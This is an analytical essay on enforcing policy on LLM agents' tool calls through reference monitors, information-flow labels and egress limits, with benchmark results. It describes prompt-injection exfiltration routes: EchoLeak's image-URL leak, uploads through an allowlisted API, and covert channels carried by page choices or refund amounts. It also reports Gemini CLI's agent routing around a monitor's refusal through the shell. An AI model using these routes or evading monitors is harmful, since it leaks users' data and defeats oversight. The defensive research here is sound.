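This is a special case of the formula that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use for detectors. If the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1 percent, a gateway that handles 100,000 calls a day could make 100 errors a day without contradicting the tests. Lowering the bound to one error a day would take about 300,000 error-free tests, and a change to the code or the policy could make those test results out of date.

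The bound also applies only to calls that resemble the test calls, and an attacker can choose calls that don't. If the engine mishandles only amounts written in an unusual number format, ordinary calls may never trigger the error, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every time. A proof can cover every possible input, including the attacker's, if its assumptions hold.

### FORGE and its Datalog rules

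*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cedar, the language used to write AgentCore's policies, has a formally verified evaluation algorithm. A correct algorithm would still apply AWS's mistaken example rule as written and refuse a refund of exactly $500.

The monitor FORGE uses policies written in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event, along with the earlier events it may depend on. Before an action runs, the monitor applies the rules to these records to derive a verdict. A denial overrides a permission, and if the rules derive neither, the operator's default applies.

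The shop could write its email rule in this form, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
AuthorRead(e, r) :- TicketAuthor(e, r).
AuthorRead(e, r) :- DependsOn(e, f), AuthorRead(f, r).
Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a, r), not AuthorRead(a, r).
```

The last rule denies an email to recipient r unless the email depends on a ticket that r wrote. In ticket 4417, the derivation has three steps:

1. The reply from read_ticket names the customer as the author, so AuthorRead holds for that reply and the customer's address.
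2. The model's next message depends on the reply, so AuthorRead holds for the message too.
3. A proposed email depends on that message, so AuthorRead holds for the email and the customer's address.

An email to the customer therefore escapes the denial. No rule derives AuthorRead for the outside address, so FORGE blocks the injected email.

Datalog helps verification because it can do less than a general programming language. In the form FORGE uses, evaluation on a finite set of facts always ends and gives exactly one result. Operators can also analyse the rules before deployment, for example to find contradictions or work out when a refund would pass. These analyses are not always complete for rules that refer to themselves, as the second rule above does.

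A precise rule can still be wrong. For example, the rules above would let an agent that had read two tickets send one customer the other's details, and FORGE would enforce them as written. FORGE can also use a language model to translate a policy from ordinary language into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the translation. They check that every requirement has a rule covering it and every rule has a requirement justifying it, and they treat the policy's correctness as a separate responsibility.

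FORGE guarantees that an action never executes if the policy derives a denial for it. This requires the monitor to intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts the monitor uses to accurately describe the events, dependencies and identities. The guarantee follows almost directly from the design once these conditions are met, so most of the difficulty lies in meeting them. The guarantee also relies on the code that intercepts actions, tracks dependencies and evaluates the rules.

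FORGE inserts its checks into agent frameworks and web libraries. The researchers acknowledge that it does not cover code that opens a network connection without those libraries.

Tracking dependencies accurately is also difficult. FORGE treats a model's message as dependent on everything in the message history the model received. Palumbo and colleagues call extra dependencies conservative because they may cause stricter blocking. This is true of a rule that denies an email because the email depends on a secret. But if a rule permits an action because the action depends on an approval, or on a ticket as in the shop's rules, an extra dependency can make the rule permit more.

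The checks are fast. On the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor with 32 agents running at once. With FORGE, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on these tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. A likely reason is that FORGE explains its denials, which gives the agent a chance to correct a mistake. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

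On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, one of FORGE's policies reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. The 0.9 percent includes some attempts that FORGE had blocked. Without those, the rate was 0.2 percent, and the remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written answer, which did not pass through the monitor.

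### A risk estimate that is never too low

Datalog facts are either true or false, but a gateway may have only a classifier's estimate of whether a file is sensitive. For such cases, Solko-Breslin and colleagues bound the risk however the estimates are correlated.

In one example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends everything to an outside vendor. File A has a 90 percent chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20 percent chance, and the redaction tool fails 10 percent of the time. Sensitive data reaches the vendor if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

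If these events are independent, the risk is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

where 0.09 is the chance that A is sensitive and the redaction fails. The worst case is

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, and B is sensitive only when A's data does not get through. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30 percent or more would allow this action if the risk were calculated assuming independence, but block it if the worst case were used.

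Computing the worst case exactly requires considering every combination of facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. The researchers' method tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. Every possible joint distribution satisfies these looser constraints, but so do some impossible ones. The maximum over this larger set therefore cannot be below the true maximum. This gives the theorem

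R ≤ R′

where R is the true worst-case risk and R′ is the monitor's estimate. An imprecise estimate can block an acceptable action, but it cannot make an action appear less risky than its worst case.

On three benchmarks and at three risk limits, the method blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit. At least 98 percent of the actions it blocked exceeded the limit. The average check took between 0.2 and 1.9 seconds, depending on the benchmark. This is slow compared with FORGE but similar to the time a model takes to respond.

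The theorem predicts the perfect detection rate, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. For the two agent benchmarks, the researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random. They also left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules because they could not compute the exact answer for comparison. These results show that the estimate is close to the true worst case on small tasks, but not that a real classifier's probabilities are right. On long tasks, the estimate can rise towards 100 percent even when each initial risk is small, and the monitor would then block safe actions.

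### A proof that withdrawing tools prevents leaks

FORGE and the probabilistic monitor both take the policy as given. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead proves that certain policies prevent leaks. The proof needs a definition of a leak that allows the agent to disclose what its task requires.

Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker observes different behaviour. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever the attacker can tell two secrets apart in this way, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart.

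For example, an assistant may plan to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar leaks nothing extra, because a genuine request would reveal the same information. But an injected instruction to include a password-reset code does leak something extra, because no request makes the reference agent send the code.

The main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence covers every tool an injection could call, and nothing restores those tools, the agent is relatively secure. This holds for every plan and for any text the model might treat as an instruction. The proof pairs each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent. When the model makes an injected call, the monitor denies it and the reference agent waits, so the attacker receives the same messages from both.

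Dongol also proved that agents could leak if they withdrew the email tool only after reading the attacker's message. A long-running assistant eventually needs its tools back, so in another version the monitor restores them only when the model starts a fresh session that contains none of the earlier text.

The theorem needs a good deal from the agent and its environment:

- A trusted component fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text.
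- Each injected instruction produces a single call, and the model does not decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's response.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through the monitor.
- The attacker cannot observe denied calls or write to the sources that the plan trusts.

The shop's agent does not qualify, because its model chooses every call. Even with a fixed plan, the fence would withdraw send_email as soon as the agent read a ticket, so the agent could not reply to customers. Gemini CLI's agent would not qualify either, because it reacted to the monitor's refusal by switching to the shell.

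The definition also doesn't cover harm that reveals nothing, such as an injected refund to the wrong customer. It can even allow a large disclosure. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone who guesses a secret whether the guess is right. For any two possible secrets, some guess will tell them apart, so an injection that reveals the whole secret still counts as relatively secure. Dongol points this out and gives a stricter definition that rejects the example. The fence theorem also holds under that stricter definition.

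Dongol applied the framework to 25 small example agents, and some of the results apply directly to gateway design. If the user approves the use of an email tool but not a specific message, an injected call can use that approval first to send private data. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the agent's steps may still learn whether a secret equals the approved reply.

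The proofs are about 31,600 lines long and written in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof. Claude Code helped write them, which matters less than it would for ordinary code because Isabelle rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. Dongol still had to check that the formal definitions matched those in the paper. The proofs concern a mathematical model of agents and monitors, so someone would have to show separately that a real gateway behaves like the model.

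The following table compares the four results with the claims at the start.

| Result | Policy matches intent | Engine is correct | Every call reaches it | Effect matches call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's verified algorithm | Not covered | Proved for the algorithm | Not covered | Not covered |
| FORGE | Assumed, with some checks in advance | Datalog defines one answer, but the code is trusted | Assumed | Assumed |
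| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' bound | Assumed | Proved that the estimate is never too low | Assumed | Assumed, from hand-written models of each tool |
| Dongol's fence theorem | Proved that the rule prevents leaks, as defined | Proved for a model of the monitor | Assumed | Assumed |

None of these results proves that every call reaches the engine or that the effect matches the call. Both depend on the deployment and the services behind the gateway, so a proof about the gateway alone cannot establish them.

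### Governed MCP's model-based layer

Son has better evidence that calls reach Governed MCP, because the list of 59 paths shows which ones the gateway checks. But its decisions are much harder to verify, because one of its six layers relies on a language model. The other five check the call's format, the agent's trust level, the call rate, known attack patterns and 12 fixed principles.

The model-based layer prompts a model to classify a call as dangerous or not and compares the model's scores for the two answers. The gateway denies the call if the confidence that it is dangerous is above 90 percent. If the confidence is between 70 and 90 percent, the gateway logs a warning and lets the call continue.

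Son removed layers in turn and repeated the test on the same 101 calls. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of dangerous calls that the gateway blocked with the share of blocked calls that were dangerous.

| Layers in use | Dangerous calls blocked, of 37 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 30 | 0.789 |
| All except attack patterns | 31 | 0.805 |
| All except the model | 10 | 0.357 |
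| All except attack patterns and the model | 9 | 0.327 |

The scores also imply that the gateway wrongly blocked nine benign calls in every configuration, so the model caught 20 more dangerous calls without increasing the number of false alarms. The test was small, though, and relied on Son's own labels.

The model's check took 358 milliseconds, roughly 30,000 times as long as the other layers and the log entry together, which took 11.3 microseconds. That delay would hardly matter to a single agent. But the gateway can run only one such check at a time, so all the agents on the machine share a limit of about 2.8 calls a second.

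The model is also part of a very large system. Anima OS, which contains the gateway, has about 286,000 lines of Rust, about 194,000 of them in the kernel. Anderson considered GCOS III, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too large to analyse. The units differ, since one line of Rust can compile to several machine instructions and a comment compiles to none, but Anima OS is clearly not the small mechanism that Anderson had in mind.

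The gateway is only part of the kernel's 194,000 lines of code, but a fault elsewhere in the kernel could alter the gateway's memory, so the size of the whole kernel matters more than the gateway's. The default model adds about seven billion numerical weights, which nobody can review like source code. Son describes the argument for mediation as structural and does not claim a formal proof for the whole system.

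### Grades against Anderson's requirements

Li and colleagues graded 11 kinds of defence against the three requirements. The table groups those with the same grades.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt; marking untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training a model to rank instructions by source, or to separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
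| Hooks on tool calls; information-flow control or a second, isolated model; limits on capabilities; proactive monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A language for runtime constraints; formal policy enforcement, as in FORGE; a host sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The division between the upper and lower rows is convincing. Defences that work through the model's input or training depend on how the model behaves, and nobody can yet show in advance how a model will respond to every text. The other defences can stop a call whatever the model does.

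The grades in the last column need careful reading because Li and colleagues ask whether someone can check the policy in advance, while Anderson asked whether someone could analyse the whole mechanism. Under Li and colleagues' test, a monitor whose correctness depends on a model gets only "partly", and a host sandbox gets a "yes". But if the sandbox is a container, it relies on the host's kernel, which is usually far larger than GCOS III.

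A "yes" for "always invoked" also covers only the path on which the defence sits. Li and colleagues make this point with the file tool's check, which the shell never called. Hooks get a "yes" although they cannot stop a search that runs on the model provider's servers, and FORGE gets one although code can open a network connection it does not cover. Grading a whole agent would require a list of paths like Son's.

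### Harms that depend on meaning

Son instead concludes from the ablation that hand-written rules are insufficient without some understanding of what a call means. In one example, a shell command that would have overwritten the machine's boot disk with zeros matched none of the attack patterns, but the model flagged it as destructive. A gateway that applies only verifiable rules may therefore miss serious harm.

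The ablation supports this conclusion for the rules Son tested, which mostly check a general agent's calls for signs of danger. A policy that permits only listed calls does not have to detect danger. The shop's gateway can block the email to the outside address without analyzing its text, and an agent without a shell cannot overwrite the boot disk with a shell command.

Narrow rules miss harm in the calls they permit. The shop's rules cannot detect a customer's lie about a broken kettle or an insult in an email to the ticket's author. A model might detect either, but it will also make mistakes. For example, one command would have hidden every file in a website's folder, and Son's model classed it as harmless.

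A gateway can use both rules and a model without making its fixed limits depend on the model. If every call needs approval from both, the model can only block calls that the rules would allow, so a proof that the rules allow no refund above $50 still holds. Governed MCP combines its layers this way, so a denial from any layer is final. However, the software that runs its model is in the kernel with the rules, and a fault in that software could damage the rules. Running the model in a separate process with no access to the rules would reduce the code that has to be correct for the limit to hold.

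FORGE also lets policy authors call a classifier from within a rule. If the rule uses the classifier only to deny actions, a classifier error cannot loosen the other limits. But if the shop let a classifier waive the $50 limit for customers it classified as deserving, the limit would be only as reliable as the classifier.

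## Data leaving through permitted tool calls

A gateway could meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still let private data out. Suppose a customer writes ticket 4431 about a late delivery and adds an instruction to put the address from ticket 4417 in the reply. The model follows the instruction, reading both tickets and emailing the address to the author of ticket 4431. The policy allows both reads and the email, so the gateway lets the address out even though it checked every call and applied every rule correctly.

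Every access in the leak is authorized. The shop's rules cover who may read a ticket and who may receive an email, but the harm comes from what the email contains. The shop could scan emails for other customers' addresses, but the model could write an address in a form that the scan would miss. A stateful rule could block all email once the agent has read a second customer's ticket, but that would disable an agent that has to compare tickets.

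### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a year after Anderson's report. A customer gives private data to a service program that somebody else wrote, and wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson divided the ways the data could leak into three kinds.

| Channel | Example with a service program | Equivalent at the shop |
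|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program writes to a file that its owner can read later | The agent saves notes in a folder that an outside contractor can open |
| Legitimate | The program hides data in the bill it sends | The agent puts one customer's address in an email to another |
| Covert | The program varies its load on the machine, which its owner can measure | The agent's choice of permitted requests depends on private data |

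A reference monitor can close storage channels, because writing to a file is an access like any other. It cannot close a legitimate channel without stopping the service, because someone needs the information that channel carries, such as a bill. Covert channels are even harder to close, because nobody designed them to carry information and a policy is therefore unlikely to mention them.

Lampson wanted the customer, rather than the program, to determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. That is feasible for a bill with a few numbers in a fixed format, but harder for a support agent's reply, which is free text and has to depend on the ticket.

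### Two leaks through approved addresses

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and put data from the documents into the address of an image in its answer. The browser then requested the image without a click. A browser policy limited images to approved domains, but these included Microsoft services that would forward a request to another address.

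Copilot was allowed to read the documents, and the browser was allowed to contact the Microsoft service. Nothing checked whether private data had gone into the image's URL, or whether an outsider's text had caused this.

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a related problem in the code interpreter of Anthropic's Claude. A restricted network setting still let the interpreter reach Anthropic's API, where customers can store files. An injected instruction could have made Claude upload a user's file through the API to the attacker's account. The allowlist checked which host received the request but not whose account it used.

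A gateway could close the second leak by removing any credential from the request and adding the company's own, so the file could go only to the company's account. The first leak is harder to close with a list of approved destinations, because data can leave through any approved service that forwards requests or publishes what it receives.

### Four bits a request

Data can also leave when the requests contain none of it. Suppose the shop's agent may fetch 16 help pages from a delivery company's website, and an attacker can see which pages it requests. The gateway allows all 16 addresses and nothing else. The agent's choice among them carries

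log₂ 16 = 4 bits

Leaking a 256-bit secret key therefore takes 256 / 4 = 64 requests, or about two minutes at 30 calls a minute. Microsoft's default limit of 100 calls in five minutes would not prevent it.

Refusing to fetch the same page twice would limit the leak but not stop it, because the order of 16 different pages can still carry log₂(16!), or about 44 bits. The refund tool can also leak data, since a refund of up to $50 can be any of 5,000 amounts in whole cents, and the amount can carry about 12 bits to the customer who receives it.

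These figures are upper limits because they assume that the model encodes the data without mistakes and that the attacker observes every request. An ordinary email is much less demanding for both the model and the attacker, so an attacker would probably use one if the policy allowed it.

### What a monitor of single runs can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why better rules about individual requests would not fully stop data from leaving through permitted calls. Schneider considered monitors that watch one execution of a program and stop it when the next step would break the policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties.

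A property is a safety property if every violation happens at a specific step in a run and nothing later in the run can undo it. "No ticket receives more than $50 in refunds" is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by stopping the refund that would take the total past $50. "Every customer eventually receives a reply" is not a safety property, because a reply could always come later.

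The property the shop wants for private data is close to noninterference, which requires that private inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes. For any two runs σ₁ and σ₂ with the same public inputs,

public output of σ₁ = public output of σ₂

Suppose the agent fetches help page 3. This leaks information about the secret only if a different secret would have led it to fetch another page, such as page 7. The monitor cannot determine whether that is true, because it observes only the run that happened. Noninterference is a relation between runs, so it is not a safety property.

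A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference, such as forbidding all outside calls after the agent reads anything private. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) rejects this rule as too restrictive for useful agents. Schneider's limit applies to monitors that only stop a run, so software that changes the output can enforce more policies. If the gateway fetched all 16 pages in a fixed order and at fixed times, the requests would reveal nothing, but up to 15 of them would be unnecessary.

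### Leaks that the answer does not reveal

The user may see no sign that data has left. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked a small agent to summarize web pages that contained hidden instructions. The agent's context held a secret, and one of its tools could make web requests. They measured success by the requests that reached their collection server rather than by the agent's answer.

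The experiment varied which of four parts of a page hid the instruction, whether the page was delivered directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four fragments. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times. Data left in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 percent), and in 95 percent of those the final answer looked harmless. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

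Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Across the configurations, the agent contacted the server in an average of about 99 percent of runs when it had to send the whole secret, and 77 percent when it had to send fragments. But a four-character fragment can look like ordinary usage data, so a filter that examines each request separately may miss it.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each.

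| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags around untrusted text | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| List of allowed domains | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses and redirects | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |

The result for the domain list is the most convincing, because the agent attempted the request every time and the list blocked it every time. The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret, because the filters examine a request only after the model has produced it and so should not reduce the number of attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model reformats secrets or avoids random-looking text when a monitor is active, but their description of the filters includes no signal to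 the model that one is active.

The attacker's domain was also clearly outside the list, so the test shows that a list stops data from going to an unlisted address. It does not cover an attacker who can read data at an approved address. The model, qwen2.5:7b, was small and had a minimal system prompt, and the secret was directly in its context, so the 88 percent is a poor estimate for current commercial agents. The table still supports putting the control outside the model.

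### What a refusal reveals

Blocking a call can release information too. Suppose the gateway lets the agent read ordinary tickets but not those in legal disputes, and an injected instruction makes the agent request ticket 4390. If the gateway replies "access denied: legal dispute", the agent learns that the customer is in a legal dispute. It can then include this in an email that the policy allows.

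*Causality Laundering* takes its name from this pattern. Ordinary data tracking misses it because the refused call returned no data to track. A single refusal may reveal only that a record exists, but an agent that tries many names can map what a company protects. Dongol therefore treats an attacker who can observe refusals as stronger than one who sees only successful calls.

ARM, the gateway in *Causality Laundering*, keeps a graph of tool calls, the data they returned and the calls it refused. Each piece of data has one of five trust levels, and a call gets the lowest level of anything it depends on, directly or indirectly. ARM also links each refused call to the agent's next call. Any influence of the refusal on that next call would occur inside the model, where ARM cannot observe it, so ARM treats the call as influenced and blocks it.

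The evaluation compared ARM with a version that checked only whether each argument had appeared in earlier calls and their results. It used three hand-built attacks: a leak through a refusal, untrusted text that passed through a formatting tool, and a contact record with a trustworthy name but an untrustworthy email address. ARM blocked all three, and the simpler version blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond.

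Each attack was designed to need one of the features that ARM adds, so the result confirms that those features work as intended but is little evidence about attacks in general. The paper gives no false-positive rate, which matters a great deal for the rule about refusals, because an honest agent that mistypes a file name and is refused would have its next call blocked too. If the published algorithm is read literally, the blocking could continue indefinitely, because each refusal marks the next call. An attacker who waits may still escape the rule, which the paper acknowledges can miss delayed leaks.

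An easier measure is to make refusals less informative. The gateway could give the same reply for forbidden and nonexistent tickets. But the agent would then have less help correcting an honest mistake, and FORGE's results suggest that explaining denials helps agents.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it, and anything derived from it, may go. FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If z is derived from x and y,

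readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is trusted only if both x and y are. Only staff and its author may read ticket 4417, and the same is true of ticket 4431. A text derived from both has only staff as permitted readers, so FIDES would block an email of it to either customer, however the model had reworded the address.

The labels cause a new difficulty. Once the model has read an untrusted ticket, everything it produces is untrusted, including its decision to send a reply. FIDES deals with this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the tool calls, which is called the planner. On ticket 4431, it could work like this:

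1. A staff member asks the agent to answer the ticket. The request is trusted.
2. The planner calls read_ticket. FIDES stores the customer's text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner has a second model, which has no tools, answer whether the ticket concerns a late delivery. The answer can only be yes or no.
4. The second model drafts a reply. FIDES stores the draft in another variable, with the labels of everything that went into it.
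5. The planner calls send_email with the author's address from the ticket system and the name of the draft's variable. The gateway checks that the decision and the address are trusted, and that the author may read the draft.

The injected instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot fetch ticket 4417. The draft can remain untrusted, because replies to customers have to depend on what the customers wrote. A policy also has to accept the yes-or-no answer in step 3, even though it comes from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues argue that an answer of one bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

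The attacker can still use the ticket to mislead the second model into answering "yes" or drafting a false promise. The sequence of calls can also reveal something about the data, because FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy. That guarantee covers data placed in a call, whether copied or derived, but not what an outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes. If the planner chose a help page based on a private answer, the 16-page channel could still leak information about that answer.

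CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the plan earlier. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any ticket text arrives. For ticket 4431, a simplified version might be:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4431)
late = ask_second_model("Is this about a late delivery?", ticket)
if late:
    reply = ask_second_model("Draft an answer.", ticket)
    send_email(4431, ticket.author, reply)
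```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which, and checks the policy at each tool call. The ticket can influence whether the email goes out, but it cannot add a line that reads another ticket. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the main difference between the two systems is that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, apart from branches written in advance, whereas FIDES lets the planner open a variable and read it. Doing so makes the planner's context untrusted and restricts what the planner may do afterwards.

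### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), which includes 629 security tests. With GPT-4o and no policy, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected goals. FIDES still carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables. With the policy on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either agent, after excluding a few that they thought the benchmark had misjudged.

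The next table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, policy on | FIDES, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text let the agent complete some of the tasks lost to the policy, except in travel. Travel tasks mostly use tools that the policy permits even after the agent has read untrusted text, so FIDES gained nothing there. GPT-4o also often misused the variables that held the hidden text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Better models will not recover all the lost tasks, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

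The perfect security result is partly due to how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company must label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use. If the shop marked its staff's notes as trusted and a customer found a way to write in them, FIDES would treat the customer's instructions as the shop's.

Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, report that such defences reduce task completion by up to 30 percent. They argue that this comparison is unfair because it compares an agent that works alone with one that would need a person to approve its risky actions. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without human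 help and reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, which makes it trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user then has to notice any hostile instruction among the ten jobs, and one mistake authorizes everything that follows. The experiments counted approvals under harmless conditions, on the assumption that the user would grant them, so they measure how often the user is interrupted, not how well people judge the text. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which is a reason for caution about endorsement.

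### When one agent instructs another

Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinator then had the result summarized and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

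All three agents worked as designed. The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the entire message as its user's request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction, and the program it wrote also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

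Lampson's rule for a similar case was that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. Here the second agent was confined, but the coordinator's message no longer showed which words came from the database. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and passes the labels along. The receiving planner reads only the instructions.

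On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are close, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected could target the boundary between them, as the researchers did. None of the agents tested had a policy on where data may go, so all three figures measure whether injected text changed the agents' actions and would not count a badly chosen recipient in the original plan. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer ordinary tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

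### Limits on content, volume and rate

Labels don't help much with data whose origin nobody recorded. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, assumes the agent is already trying to leak data and aims to limit how much it can send. All outgoing text passes through a series of stages. The first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, and puts data fields in a standard order. Later stages look for credentials and random-looking text, standardize word choice, and control when messages leave.

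The monitor also gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits that refills at a fixed rate. A long string of random-looking characters uses up part of it. When the allowance is gone, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Unlike a filter that examines one request at a time, the monitor can add up the fragments of a secret split across requests, if it flags each fragment as suspicious.

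Metere tested the text stages with programs that hid random bits in messages and tried to recover them. With every stage enforcing, no hidden bits got through. In the default setting, where only the stages least likely to damage a message enforce their decisions, the channels' average capacity fell by 60.2 percent. The average is the wrong measure, because an attacker will choose whichever channel is still open. Four of the tested channels kept their full capacity by default, including spacing and the choice between synonyms, though the monitor recorded them.

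Metere works for the company behind the monitor and wrote both the attacks and the defence, so the finding that nothing got through covers only those attacks. Full enforcement can also alter a carefully formatted table or block a legitimate attachment, and sending messages at a constant rate makes users wait. Cleaning the text would not close the 16-page channel, because each request is for an ordinary address.

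Limits on destinations and rate do reduce that channel. If the agent can make r requests a minute and choose among n destinations, the choice carries at most

C = r × log₂ n bits a minute

Leaving aside what the timing of requests could reveal, the limits have these effects:

| Limit | Capacity, bits a minute | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a 1 MB customer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pages, 30 requests a minute | 120 | About 2 minutes | 46 days |
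| 2 pages, 30 requests a minute | 30 | About 9 minutes | 6 months |
| 16 pages, 1 request a minute | 4 | 64 minutes | Almost 4 years |

Such limits protect large collections of data well but short secrets badly, so a key is better protected by keeping it where the agent cannot read it. The limits also slow down legitimate work and do little to stop leaks through email. A single permitted message could carry a 256-bit key, which fits into 43 characters in a common encoding. Metere points out that even an agent restricted to one fixed message can reveal one bit by sending it or not.

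### Private data, untrusted text and an outside recipient

This kind of leak requires private data, text that an attacker can influence, and a way to send the data to the attacker. If a task can do without one of these, removing it is safer than monitoring all three. The shop's agent has to read and answer customers' messages, but it doesn't need every customer's data at once. The shop could start a new session for each ticket, with a credential that opens only that customer's records. Even if the agent followed an injected instruction, it could then disclose only what the recipient already has a right to know. However, the agent could no longer notice that ten customers had reported the same fault.

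Internal notes are harder to handle because the agent may need information that the customer must not read, such as why the customer should not get a refund. With FIDES, the second model could read the note and return only yes or no. The customer learns that answer anyway from whether the refund arrives. A reply that gave the real reason would need a person's approval, because its label would permit only staff to read it.

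Some tasks need all three throughout. Suppose the shop had an agent negotiate prices with a supplier, using confidential sales figures and the supplier's own emails. A good offer depends on the figures, so it reveals something about them. A policy that prevented all disclosure would also prevent the negotiation. A manager who reads each message before it is sent can catch a sales figure stated openly, but probably not one hidden in the choice of words.

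The shop could instead have the agent choose from five offers that the manager wrote in advance. The choice would reveal at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits per message. But the agent could no longer answer supplier questions that the manager had not anticipated.

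## Placing the check at the operating system, the network or the resource

A company can also put the check below the tool gateway, in the operating system or network, or behind it, in the service that carries out the action. A check in any of these places covers some actions the gateway misses, but it receives different information about them.

### One refund from four positions

Suppose the shop's agent can refund $40 on ticket 4417 by calling issue_refund. It can also use run_shell to start a script that makes the same refund with a credential the refund service accepts. Nothing forces the script's traffic through the gateway.

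| Position | What it receives for the issue_refund call | What it receives for the script |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | issue_refund, ticket 4417, $40 | At most, the command that starts the script |
| System-call monitor on the agent's machine | A connection to the gateway | The script starts, reads a credential file and connects to an address on port 443 |
| Network proxy that does not decrypt | The gateway's host name | The refund service's host name |
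| Network proxy that decrypts | The tool call, with ticket and amount | A web request, with ticket and amount |
| Refund service | A $40 refund on ticket 4417, with the gateway's credential | A $40 refund on ticket 4417, with the script's credential |

The system-call monitor covers every program on the machine, so it could stop the script from reading the credential. It cannot apply the $50 cap, because a $5,000 refund would produce the same connection as a smaller one.

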